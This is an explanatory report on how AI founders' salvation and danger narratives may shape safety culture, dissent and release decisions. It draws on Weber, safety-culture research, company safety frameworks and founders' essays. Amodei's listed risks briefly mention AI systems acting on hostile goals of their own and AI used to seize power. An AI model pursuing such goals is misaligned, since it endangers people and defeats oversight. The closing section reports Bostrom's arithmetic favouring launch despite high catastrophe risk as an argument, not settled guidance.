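# How charismatic founder narratives affect safety culture and risk tolerance at AI companies

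## What are charismatic authority, safety culture and risk tolerance?

A founder narrative is the story a founder tells about why a company exists, what it will achieve and why these people must do it. Most technology companies have one, but leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies make unusually large claims in theirs, such as that their systems will cure disease, end scarcity or decide whether humanity survives. Staff who believe such a story, and believe in the person telling it, may object less, act more slowly on reported flaws and release products with less caution. But a founder who constantly talks about danger might make a company more careful.

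Most of the AI evidence concerns four companies. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and became its chief executive in 2019. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and in 2023 took charge of the merged Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk, who also co-founded OpenAI, started xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023.

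### Charismatic authority

Charismatic authority is power that rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional qualities. The term comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) identifies three grounds on which people accept commands as legitimate. Under legal authority, people obey a set of rules, and obey an official only as far as the rules give that official power. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position that custom has sanctified, such as a king or the head of a clan. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they trust that person's revelation, heroism or exemplary character.

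In Weber's account, charismatic authority depends only on how followers regard the leader, whether or not they are right. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler.

Charismatic authority matters for safety because it can make it hard to disagree with the leader. In Weber's account, followers have a duty to recognize the leader's gift, and the leader treats those who resist as "delinquent in duty". The leader's staff have no fixed areas of responsibility, no formal rules and no career ladder. The leader calls them to the work and intervenes wherever their performance seems inadequate. Weber described bureaucratic legal authority as nearly the opposite, with defined responsibilities, technical qualifications, written records of decisions and a right to take complaints to superiors. An engineer with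 doubts about a product needs roughly these things, although Weber did not have engineers in mind.

Charismatic authority has no legal basis, so leaders must keep proving that they have exceptional gifts. If a leader goes too long without success, and above all if followers stop benefiting, the authority is likely to disappear. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a drought or flood. At a company, a founder who needs another success has a reason to release products early and hear little about their flaws, but also has much to lose from a visible disaster.

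Weber thought that charisma exists in pure form only while a movement is starting, and then turns into custom, rules or a mixture of both, a process he called routinization. The pressure for this change comes largely from the staff. A few enthusiasts will live for the cause alone, but most followers eventually want an income, a family life and a secure position. When the leader dies or leaves, the group also has to settle the succession. It may search for a new leader by known signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for the Dalai Lama, accept the old leader's choice, or treat charisma as hereditary. It may also attach charisma to an office. Swatos, in *Routinization*, gives ordained clergy as the standard case, since their office sanctifies their acts regardless of their character.

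A company routinizes charismatic authority through job descriptions, hiring tests, regular board meetings and written policies. This usually causes conflict, because people do not easily forget the leader's personal claims. If a founder can quickly set aside a published safety rule, routinization is incomplete.

No AI company is a pure case of charismatic authority, and Weber did not expect to find pure cases anywhere. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all held legally defined offices, and their employees draw salaries, which conflicts with Weber's view that pure charisma involves disdain for regular economic activity. Companies differ in how much employees' obedience depends on the leader personally.

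Charisma is hard to measure. *Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the later research and found that most scholars had defined charisma as an unexplained gift, while many defined it by its effects on followers. Defining it by its effects makes any test circular. If a charismatic founder is by definition one whom staff follow devotedly, finding that charismatic founders have deferential staff adds no information. Questionnaires in which employees rate their leader have a related problem, because something else, such as a run of commercial success, may be influencing the ratings.

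Their replacement definition of charisma is "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". A signal is something visible that a person does partly to communicate. The charismatic leader justifies the mission by appeal to right and wrong, makes it vivid through metaphor and story, and shows conviction through emotion. By this definition, a person can be charismatic and have no influence, because charisma only influences people who share the leader's values. Others may loathe the leader.

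Antonakis and colleagues add that observers infer a leader's competence from these signals, even though the signals need not carry accurate information about it. Observers also give the leader the benefit of the doubt when the situation is uncertain. AI development is highly uncertain, because nobody has yet seen the next version of the technology. The researchers do expect leaders who promise what cannot be achieved to lose credibility in the long run, which is close to Weber's point about proof.

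The two accounts can be used together if researchers distinguish signaling from charismatic authority. Signaling is the founder's behavior, which a researcher can code from a transcript. Followers may or may not respond by granting the founder charismatic authority, and experiments can vary the signaling and observe whether they do.

### Founder narratives and their two framings

A complete founder narrative has an origin, a promised achievement and a chosen group. For example, the founder of a company that makes drug-design software might tell new recruits, "My brother died waiting for a drug nobody thought worth making. We are going to make all of them, and nobody outside this room is stubborn enough to try."

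A founder can easily use both salvation framing and danger framing in one speech. Salvation framing presents the company's product as what will rescue or transform humanity. The founder might say, "Within twenty years our software will have ended disease." Danger framing presents the technology as a possible catastrophe that the company exists to prevent. The same founder might say, "Software like this could design a plague, so careful people had better build it first."

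Neither framing requires charisma, since a dull speaker can also promise to end disease. Charisma doesn't require a grand story either, and a magnetic founder can build a devoted following around a business that sells cheap furniture. A company in trouble may have had a grand story, a revered founder or both, and researchers cannot always separate the two from the available cases.

### Safety culture

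The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and expanded on it in 1988 (IAEA, 1998). By 1991 writers on nuclear safety were increasingly using the term, but the earlier reports had left its meaning open to interpretation and had given little guidance on how to assess it, so the IAEA published a third report devoted to the concept.

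Rolina (2018), in *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture*, reproduces the 1991 definition of safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make the safety of nuclear plants "an overriding priority". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) gives in full, is broader. It covers protection and safety issues in general, which should "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

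Other industries adopted the idea and defined it in different ways. *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and notes that none is universal. For studying companies, the most useful definition is neutral: the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards when no rule settles the matter. In this sense, every organization has a safety culture, good or bad. The nuclear definition, however, applies only to organizations that put safety first, a standard that would be hard to reconcile with a world-changing mission.

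The British psychologist James Reason broke the idea into parts. *The case for change*, an article on the wellbeing of aviation workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, lists the five:

- An informed culture: the people who run the system know its current hazards.
- A reporting culture: staff are willing to report errors and near misses, their own included.
- A just culture: staff know where the line runs between an honest mistake and reckless conduct, and trust managers to respect it.
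- A flexible culture: in an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.
- A learning culture: the organization draws conclusions from its reports and actually changes something.

The parts of a safety culture depend on one another. Without justice, people stop reporting problems, and the people in charge are no longer informed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes what a just culture requires in practice, following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The organization keeps its judgment of mishaps separate from performance reviews, allows appeals, and involves people from across the organization who understand the work. It also settles who chooses the judges, so that the choice is not simply made at the top. A founder whose word is final will find this last requirement hard to accept.

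The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations by how they handle bad news. Pathological organizations hide information, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. Geraghty reproduces Westrum's table in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*. In the table, the pathological organization "shoots" its messengers, the bureaucratic one neglects them and the generative one trains them. After a failure, the pathological organization looks for a scapegoat, the bureaucratic one for justice and the generative one for the cause.

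Westrum traced the types to what leaders care about. Leaders of pathological organizations care about personal power and glory, those of bureaucratic organizations about rules and departmental turf, and those of generative organizations about the mission. Westrum considered the generative type the healthiest, which suggests that a strong mission need not harm safety. But Westrum distinguishes devotion to a mission from devotion to a person, and a charismatic founder narrative combines the two. Westrum also conceded that the evidence linking these types to safety records was suggestive but far from settled.

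Psychological safety is a narrower idea. The organizational scholar Amy Edmondson defined it in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, asking a naive question or telling the boss that the plan is wrong. Because it only describes how safe people feel speaking up, a team can have a high level of it even if the company ignores everything the team reports.

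Researchers already use these concepts to study automated systems. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Dobbe recounts that American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency. The investigators attributed these failings to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Dobbe's other example is Boeing, which skipped checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automated controls, even though the aviation industry is famous for its attention to safety.

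### Risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm an organization accepts in return for an expected benefit. Engineers in older industries express it as a number. American aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers do the same by setting a ceiling on the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, per unit of time. When severity can't be quantified, a developer can describe a scenario and cap its probability, for instance at a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

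Such a ceiling is of little use on the day of a launch, so Campos and colleagues translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and one for a control indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards block. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold before work continues. The developer's choice of risk tolerance and risk threshold determines the minimum strength of the safeguards.

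The safety frameworks that AI companies publish have some of this if-then structure. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. xAI was among the companies that promised in 2024 to publish one. But in early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no developer that had explicitly stated its risk tolerance in the way they recommend. Companies were setting it implicitly through the safeguards they chose.

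An outsider therefore has to infer a company's risk tolerance from where it sets its release thresholds, whether it keeps to them, and how often it delays or cancels a product on safety grounds. This inference is unreliable because a company may delay a model that does not work yet and call the delay caution. It may also release a model early because its leaders underestimate the risk, not because they accept more risk than a rival would. Risk tolerance can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Dobbe cites the finding of Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of safety research, that systems tend to move toward higher risk, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates.

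### From story to release

The claim that founder narratives weaken safety involves three causal steps. First, the founder tells the story. Then staff, managers and directors come to believe it and to believe in the founder. Finally, that belief changes how they handle dissent, flaws and releases.

Any step in this chain can fail. Employees may hear the story every week and be unmoved by it, or they may act as believers would without believing it. Weber noted that people feign loyalty out of opportunism, obey out of material self-interest, or submit because they have no acceptable alternative. An engineer who keeps quiet to protect a large grant of shares looks the same from outside as one who keeps quiet out of belief in the founder. Silence at a founder-led company is therefore poor evidence for the claim unless something else shows that the silent people believed.

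Dissent can be assessed by whether people who knew of a hazard told someone with the power to act before the release or accident, and by what happened to them afterward. Researchers call speaking up in this way "voice" and knowingly withholding the problem "silence." Counting complaints alone can mislead. When Edmondson compared hospital units, those with open, coaching supervisors reported far more errors than those with strict ones, with a tenfold gap between the extremes. The open units were probably not making ten times as many mistakes. Similarly, a company with many recorded objections may be healthier than one with none.

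The indicator for the response to flaws is how long the company took, after the first internal report, to fix the problem, restrict the product or withdraw it. Comparisons are fair only if the flaws are similarly severe and someone can date the first report of each.

Caution in release has the most public indicator, which is how a company's conduct compares with its own published rules. The comparison covers whether the company finished the tests its framework required before launch, whether it ever held a model back because of a test result, and whether it loosened a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

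The companies hold most of the other evidence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed weak safety culture and the suppression of internal concerns among the ways an AI developer could cause a disaster, but outsiders have had little means of checking for either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine safety culture and safety decisions by reviewing governance records and interviewing staff. They judge that even the best current outside assessments rely heavily on information the company supplies and mainly cover the properties of particular systems. Much of what the public knows about dissent inside AI companies comes from resignations, leaks and lawsuits, which leave out cases where someone raised a problem and a manager quietly fixed it.

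## What do AI founders promise, and how has their rhetoric been studied?

AI founders publish their stories, often at great length, so they are easy to find. Four elements of these stories bear on safety: the promised future, the threat to it, the time limit, and the people who are supposed to act.

### Promised futures

The "singularity" is an old name for the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. In his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argued that with both and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. His reasoning relies on feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research, the money it earns pays for more data centers, and robots eventually build the factories that make more robots. The cost of intelligence would then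 fall to near the cost of electricity. Altman expected systems with novel insights in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027, and possibly the start of space colonization by about 2035. In his account, the singularity is gentle because daily life carries on, and people still love their families and swim in lakes.

Amodei's promise is mostly medical, and he argues for it in detail. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often years after they first became possible, so Amodei infers that talent is the bottleneck. He argues that powerful AI might speed up these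 discoveries tenfold and deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He doubts that it could speed them up a hundredfold, because experiments would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow.

Amodei says the results would include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, at least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method to draw up this list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

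Musk has made a broader promise with less argument. Kanchwala reports in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that at a White House event in September 2026, Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome of advanced AI. He predicted a "universal high income." He also predicted that everyone would get better healthcare than he gets himself, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*. According to Hilotin in *Elon Musk*, he expects humanoid robots, which his car company Tesla is developing, to help raise living standards around the world.

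Hassabis's early mission for DeepMind was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In April 2025 he told the American television program *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease within about a decade.

Predictions this large can come true, as Altman's forecast for 2026 did. Late that year, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese transcript of an Altman interview. Identifying salvation framing in a speech therefore doesn't show that the speaker is exaggerating.

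### Threats and deadlines

Altman spends little of his 2025 essay on threats. He mentions lost jobs, control of AI by too few people, and small flaws that do great harm because hundreds of millions of people use the same system. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, that is, guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he gives no test for when alignment is solved, and he opens the essay by declaring that the takeoff has already started.

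Amodei turned to danger in an essay of some 20,000 words, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a "rite of passage" and lists five risks:

- AI systems might act on hostile goals of their own.
- Terrorists might use them to kill on a large scale.
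- A government or company might use them to seize power.
- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Very rapid change might destabilize society in ways nobody foresees.

He wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it might also take considerably longer. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

Amodei also argues that nobody can stop the technology. He says the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He would instead deny those countries advanced chips, which might give the democracies a few years to build more carefully. His weakest premise is that an agreement can't be enforced, since inspectors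 might be able to monitor large data centers, and he gives it only a sentence. His central metaphor of adolescence makes the technology seem inevitable, because a teenager can't decline to grow up. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, a critical review from UIC Law Library, describes humanity as a teenager with the keys to a supercar, which doesn't imply the same inevitability because the teenager can hand back the keys.

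Altman's account of the threat from AI changed during 2026. In July he named AI authoritarianism as the greatest risk and said that trading freedom for safety had always been a net loss in the long run, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥特曼最新访谈：别指望AI开启每周4小时工作制*, a Chinese summary of an interview with him. By November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for smarter AI but also limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that under the proposal, the AI labs would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up.

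Altman's dates are less precise than they sound. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", and in December 2026 he said on a podcast that it was "on the eve of the singularity". In the same conversation, APPSO reports, he described himself as a longtime accelerationist who now took limits on AI's capabilities seriously.

Musk warned about the dangers of AI before he founded xAI. In 2014 he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that July he announced xAI. In May 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

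### Who is supposed to act

Altman says "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building a brain for the world. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 he described to his staff three possible ways to develop AI safely. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gives the details. Governments could create an inspection agency like the IAEA. The leading labs could merge, which Altman called the "Demis" plan, after Hassabis. Or one company could get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, which he called the "Eliezer" plan, after the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Altman preferred the agency and rejected the single dominant company, but he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime.

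Amodei gives the leading role to a coalition of democracies working closely with private AI companies. In his 2026 essay, he writes that the first step is for "those closest to the technology" to tell the truth about the situation. Musk launched xAI with the argument that an AI built to be as curious as possible would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

In all these accounts the founder's own company keeps building. Amodei is nevertheless wary of the heroic role. In 2024 he complained about AI leaders who talk as if each were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and said it was dangerous to see practical technical goals in essentially religious terms. In a 2026 essay he rejected prophecies of doom for much the same reason, yet he ended it by saying that survival depends on "our spirit and our soul". His warnings are good evidence that he knows the risk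 of grandiosity, but they can't show how his employees interpret what he says.

### Are these stories religious?

Scholars compared technological promises with religion long before Amodei did. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the Western enthusiasm for invention to medieval Christianity. He argued that the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena began to treat the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Noble followed this idea through Roger Bacon and Francis Bacon to the twentieth-century builders of atomic weapons, spacecraft and AI. He objected that people who seek transcendence through machines neglect the needs of people alive now.

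Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, and found a pattern he knew from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Writers in both traditions divide the world into good and bad, feel alienated from its present state, expect a transcendent new world, and promise people new bodies to live in it. For Moravec and Kurzweil, mind and computation are good, the mortal body is bad, and the new body is a machine. Geraci also argued that such promises brought prestige and money to robotics and AI research.

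The founders' essays fit this pattern only in part. Amodei promises much longer lives and control over one's own body, but he thinks copying minds into computers probably won't happen within the decade he describes. He also spends pages on what slows laboratories down. Altman expects some people to "plug in" to machines and many others to live much as before.

A resemblance to religion doesn't make a prediction false, and people can want to cure cancer for entirely secular reasons. The thousand-year lineage Noble traces is weak evidence about what any particular engineer believes today. The comparison is more useful for suggesting questions to ask staff, such as whether they think anything could prove the founder wrong.

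The sociology of expectations explains the effects of grand promises without assuming that anyone believes them. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed work on how promises attract money, recruit allies and coordinate people who have never met. A promise can also become an obligation. For decades chipmakers treated Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, as a schedule. Each company assumed its rivals would meet it and spent money to keep up, which helped make the forecast come true. Altman and Amodei may be setting a similar schedule when they predict the year advanced AI will arrive.

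Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance, described a "certainty trough", in which doubt about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it but don't do the technical work. The people who produce the technical knowledge know its weaknesses, and outsiders hostile to the technology doubt it too. His account predicts that the strongest believers in an AI company would be managers, salespeople and investors, who also have a large say in release dates.

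### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced these promises to seven movements. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they coined an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, money and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the movements explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things a person can.

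Critics object that the acronym TESCREAL lumps rivals together. Yudkowsky, a central figure in rationalism, wants an international halt to advanced AI development, while many singularitarians want to go faster. Effective altruists disagree about whether to work for AI companies at all. Gebru and Torres treat the people who fear AGI and the people who welcome it as two wings of one movement, since both expect AGI to decide humanity's future. Altman, Amodei and Musk have all described AGI both as something to fear and as something to welcome, which supports this view. But because the label covers both Yudkowsky and his opponents, it can't be used to predict whether a company will delay a release.

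Another objection is that the paper argues from association. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. We can infer little from this about a software engineer who donates to buy malaria nets and has read some longtermist philosophy. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, argued in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that critics were turning a varied intellectual history into a conspiracy theory. To show that these beliefs influenced a company, a researcher would need evidence that its leaders held one of them and made a particular decision because of it.

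One of Gebru and Torres's arguments holds even if the genealogy is wrong. Engineers test a product against a defined purpose and set of conditions. A system meant to do anything for anyone has neither, so nobody can fully test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with narrower purposes.

### Belief inside OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao has published the most detailed account of quasi-religious belief at an AI company, much of it about Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. In 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. At a leadership retreat, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals, according to two people familiar with the event. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao adds that Sutskever spoke of building a bunker for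 OpenAI's scientists before the company released AGI. One researcher told her that Sutskever and some colleagues literally expected AGI to bring "a rapture".

Hao also points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman wrote that the most successful founders set out to build "something closer to a religion" and later find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Altman was writing about startups in general, two years before OpenAI existed.

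The book draws on correspondence, internal documents and about 300 interviews with some 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees and executives. That is a lot of access to a secretive company, but many of the sources are anonymous, OpenAI and Altman did not cooperate, and people with strong feelings about a company are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Books also tend to favor striking scenes over dull meetings. Hao's evidence shows that some senior people at OpenAI talked about AGI in religious terms, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

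Sutskever also doesn't fit two simpler theories well. He did the technical work himself, so on MacKenzie's account he should have been among the doubters. He also believed in AGI more than in the chief executive, since he voted with other directors to remove Altman in November 2023.

### The companies' safety documents

Unlike founders' essays, most of a company's public statements are impersonal. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 of these institutional documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results from each, and filtered out duplicates, marketing and texts by outsiders. They finished collecting the documents by July 2025. The set contained 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

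They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording makes some people's power seem natural or deserved. Two of the researchers developed a list of codes using random samples of the documents, and one of them then coded the full set. The team looked for patterns in what the companies discussed, how they discussed it and what they left out.

De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would face consequences if harm occurred. All three companies supported some form of outside oversight and were careful about its limits. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google warned governments against hasty changes to liability law.

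The companies also presented safety as something nobody can finish before release. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" to justify iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting problems that appear in use. De and colleagues argue that this emphasis on unpredictability leaves the companies room to fail. They may be right, but OpenAI's statement is also true, and a company that claimed to foresee every misuse would be more worrying. Discourse analysis can't show whether such an admission is honest or just convenient when the wording would be the same either way.

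Another pattern was the use of metaphors. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft. These comparisons present AI as dangerous but manageable. They also give Anthropic some of the credibility of industries in which a regulator can ground the aircraft or shut down the plant.

De and colleagues cite Weber's three types of authority, but the authority they describe rests on technical expertise, ethical commitments, boards and committees, and little of it depends on one person's gifts. The companies may have routinized their founders' charisma. The sampling could also explain the finding, because the team chose official company documents and avoided individually authored texts, which excluded the founders' essays.

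For anyone interested in safety, the study's largest gap is that it doesn't show how the companies act. A reader can learn from the documents that OpenAI has a safety committee, but not whether the committee ever delayed a model over the chief executive's objection, or whether employees believe the public statements. De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only public communication and that their readings are interpretive, and they suggest interviews and fieldwork with developers as a next step. Their sample also leaves out xAI.

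### Coding a founder's words

Researchers can measure charismatic signaling more directly by counting rhetorical devices. John Antonakis, Marika Fenley and Sue Liechti, in *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), trained people to use a set of charismatic leadership tactics. Nine are verbal:

- metaphors and comparisons
- stories
- contrasts
- rhetorical questions
- three-part lists
- statements of moral conviction
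- statements of what the group feels
- ambitious goals
- confidence that the group can reach them

Three more involve the voice, face and gestures. In one experiment, 34 managers were randomly assigned to training or a control group, and three months later coworkers rated the trained managers as more charismatic. In another, 41 business students gave a speech before and after training, and the later versions scored higher.

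The last six sentences of Altman's 2025 essay make a convenient sample, beginning where he describes what kind of company OpenAI is.

| Altman's words | Tactics |
|---|---|
| "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company" | Contrast with the "lot of things" OpenAI has become |
| "most of the path in front of us is now lit" | Metaphor, confidence |
| "We feel extraordinarily grateful to get to do what we do" | What the group feels |
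| "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp" | Ambitious goal, confidence |
| "more crazy than our current predictions about 2030" | Contrast between past and future surprises, confidence |
| "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" | Three-part list |

The passage uses six of the nine verbal tactics. It has no story, rhetorical question or moral conviction, although another coder might count the look back to 2020 as a very short story. Amodei's closing paragraphs in 2026 would count as expressing moral conviction, because he asks people to "stand on principle" even when doing so threatens their income and safety.

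This kind of coding doesn't measure whether a promise is plausible. Altman's sentence uses "too cheap to meter," a phrase Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, applied to future electricity in 1954. Nuclear power never became that cheap, but Altman's sentence would get the same score if it had. The score also leaves out the conditions he sets earlier in the essay, including that someone must first solve alignment. No tactic on the list covers the form of his last sentence, which begins "May we" and reads like a blessing, though Noble and Geraci would probably have started with it.

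The score also doesn't record what a leader wants people to do. A founder might tell the staff, "Other companies count their launches. We count the people we didn't hurt, and we will wait as long as that takes." This founder uses a contrast, moral conviction and an ambitious goal to ask for a delay.

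## How can a promise of salvation change which risks seem acceptable?

A promise of salvation can change a release decision even when everyone agrees on how dangerous the product is. If the product will save lives, people will die while it is delayed, and those who believe this may accept a risk they would refuse for an ordinary product. Their reasoning is not foolish, and drug regulators face the same problem when they decide how long to test a treatment while patients wait for it.

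### The delay rule

A company is better off delaying a launch if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up. The avoided loss is the reduction in accident probability times the loss from an accident, and the benefit given up is the monthly benefit times the months of delay.

In an example with invented numbers, three more months of testing would cut the probability of an accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and the product would do 5 units of good a month. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 20 units (2% of 1,000) and gives up 15 units of benefit, so the company should wait, but by a margin of only 5 units.

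Now suppose the founder convinces everyone that the product will do ten times as much good, or 50 units a month, without changing anyone's view of the accident. A three-month delay would then give up 150 units of good and still save only 20, so the company should launch.

Framing the technology as dangerous favors waiting. If staff also come to believe that an accident would do 100,000 units of harm, waiting saves 2% of that, or 2,000 units, and loses 150. But a founder who talks about danger may add that a rival will build the technology anyway. If 95% of the harm would happen regardless, the company's caution affects only the remaining 5,000 units. Waiting then saves only 100 units, less than the 150 it loses, so launching again seems better. A founder who has warned of catastrophe can therefore recommend the same launch date as one who never mentioned it.

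Nobody can measure most of these inputs, and the least certain is how much waiting would reduce the probability of an accident. Some staff may believe that they learn little from testing and that only real use exposes flaws, which is the usual argument for iterative deployment. For them the reduction is close to zero, so even an enormous potential loss can't justify waiting.

### Why large stakes don't by themselves favor haste

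An accident bad enough to end the company's project, or humanity, would also destroy the promised future, but the invented numbers treat the benefit and the loss as unrelated. Suppose the product would deliver B units of good a month for N months, and an accident would destroy all of it. The loss is then B × N, and waiting is better if the expected loss it avoids, 0.02 × B × N, is greater than the benefit it gives up, 3 × B. B cancels out, so waiting is better whenever the good future would last more than 150 months, or twelve and a half years, however good it is.

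In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made this argument on the scale of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He estimated that every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives if people had biological bodies, and about 10^29 if they were simulated minds. Speeding up technology would therefore seem to do more good than almost anything else.

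Bostrom concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might change when people settle them by years or decades. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He wrote that safety should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally.

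He allowed one important exception, for people who hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, we owe our concern mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and the absence of new people is no loss. If they also think technology might greatly extend life, they have a reason to hurry, because people alive today could die before it arrives. Speed then matters roughly as much as safety.

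### Bostrom's case for launching sooner

Bostrom (2026) works out that exception in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people alive today. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

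In his simplest model, the average living person has 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

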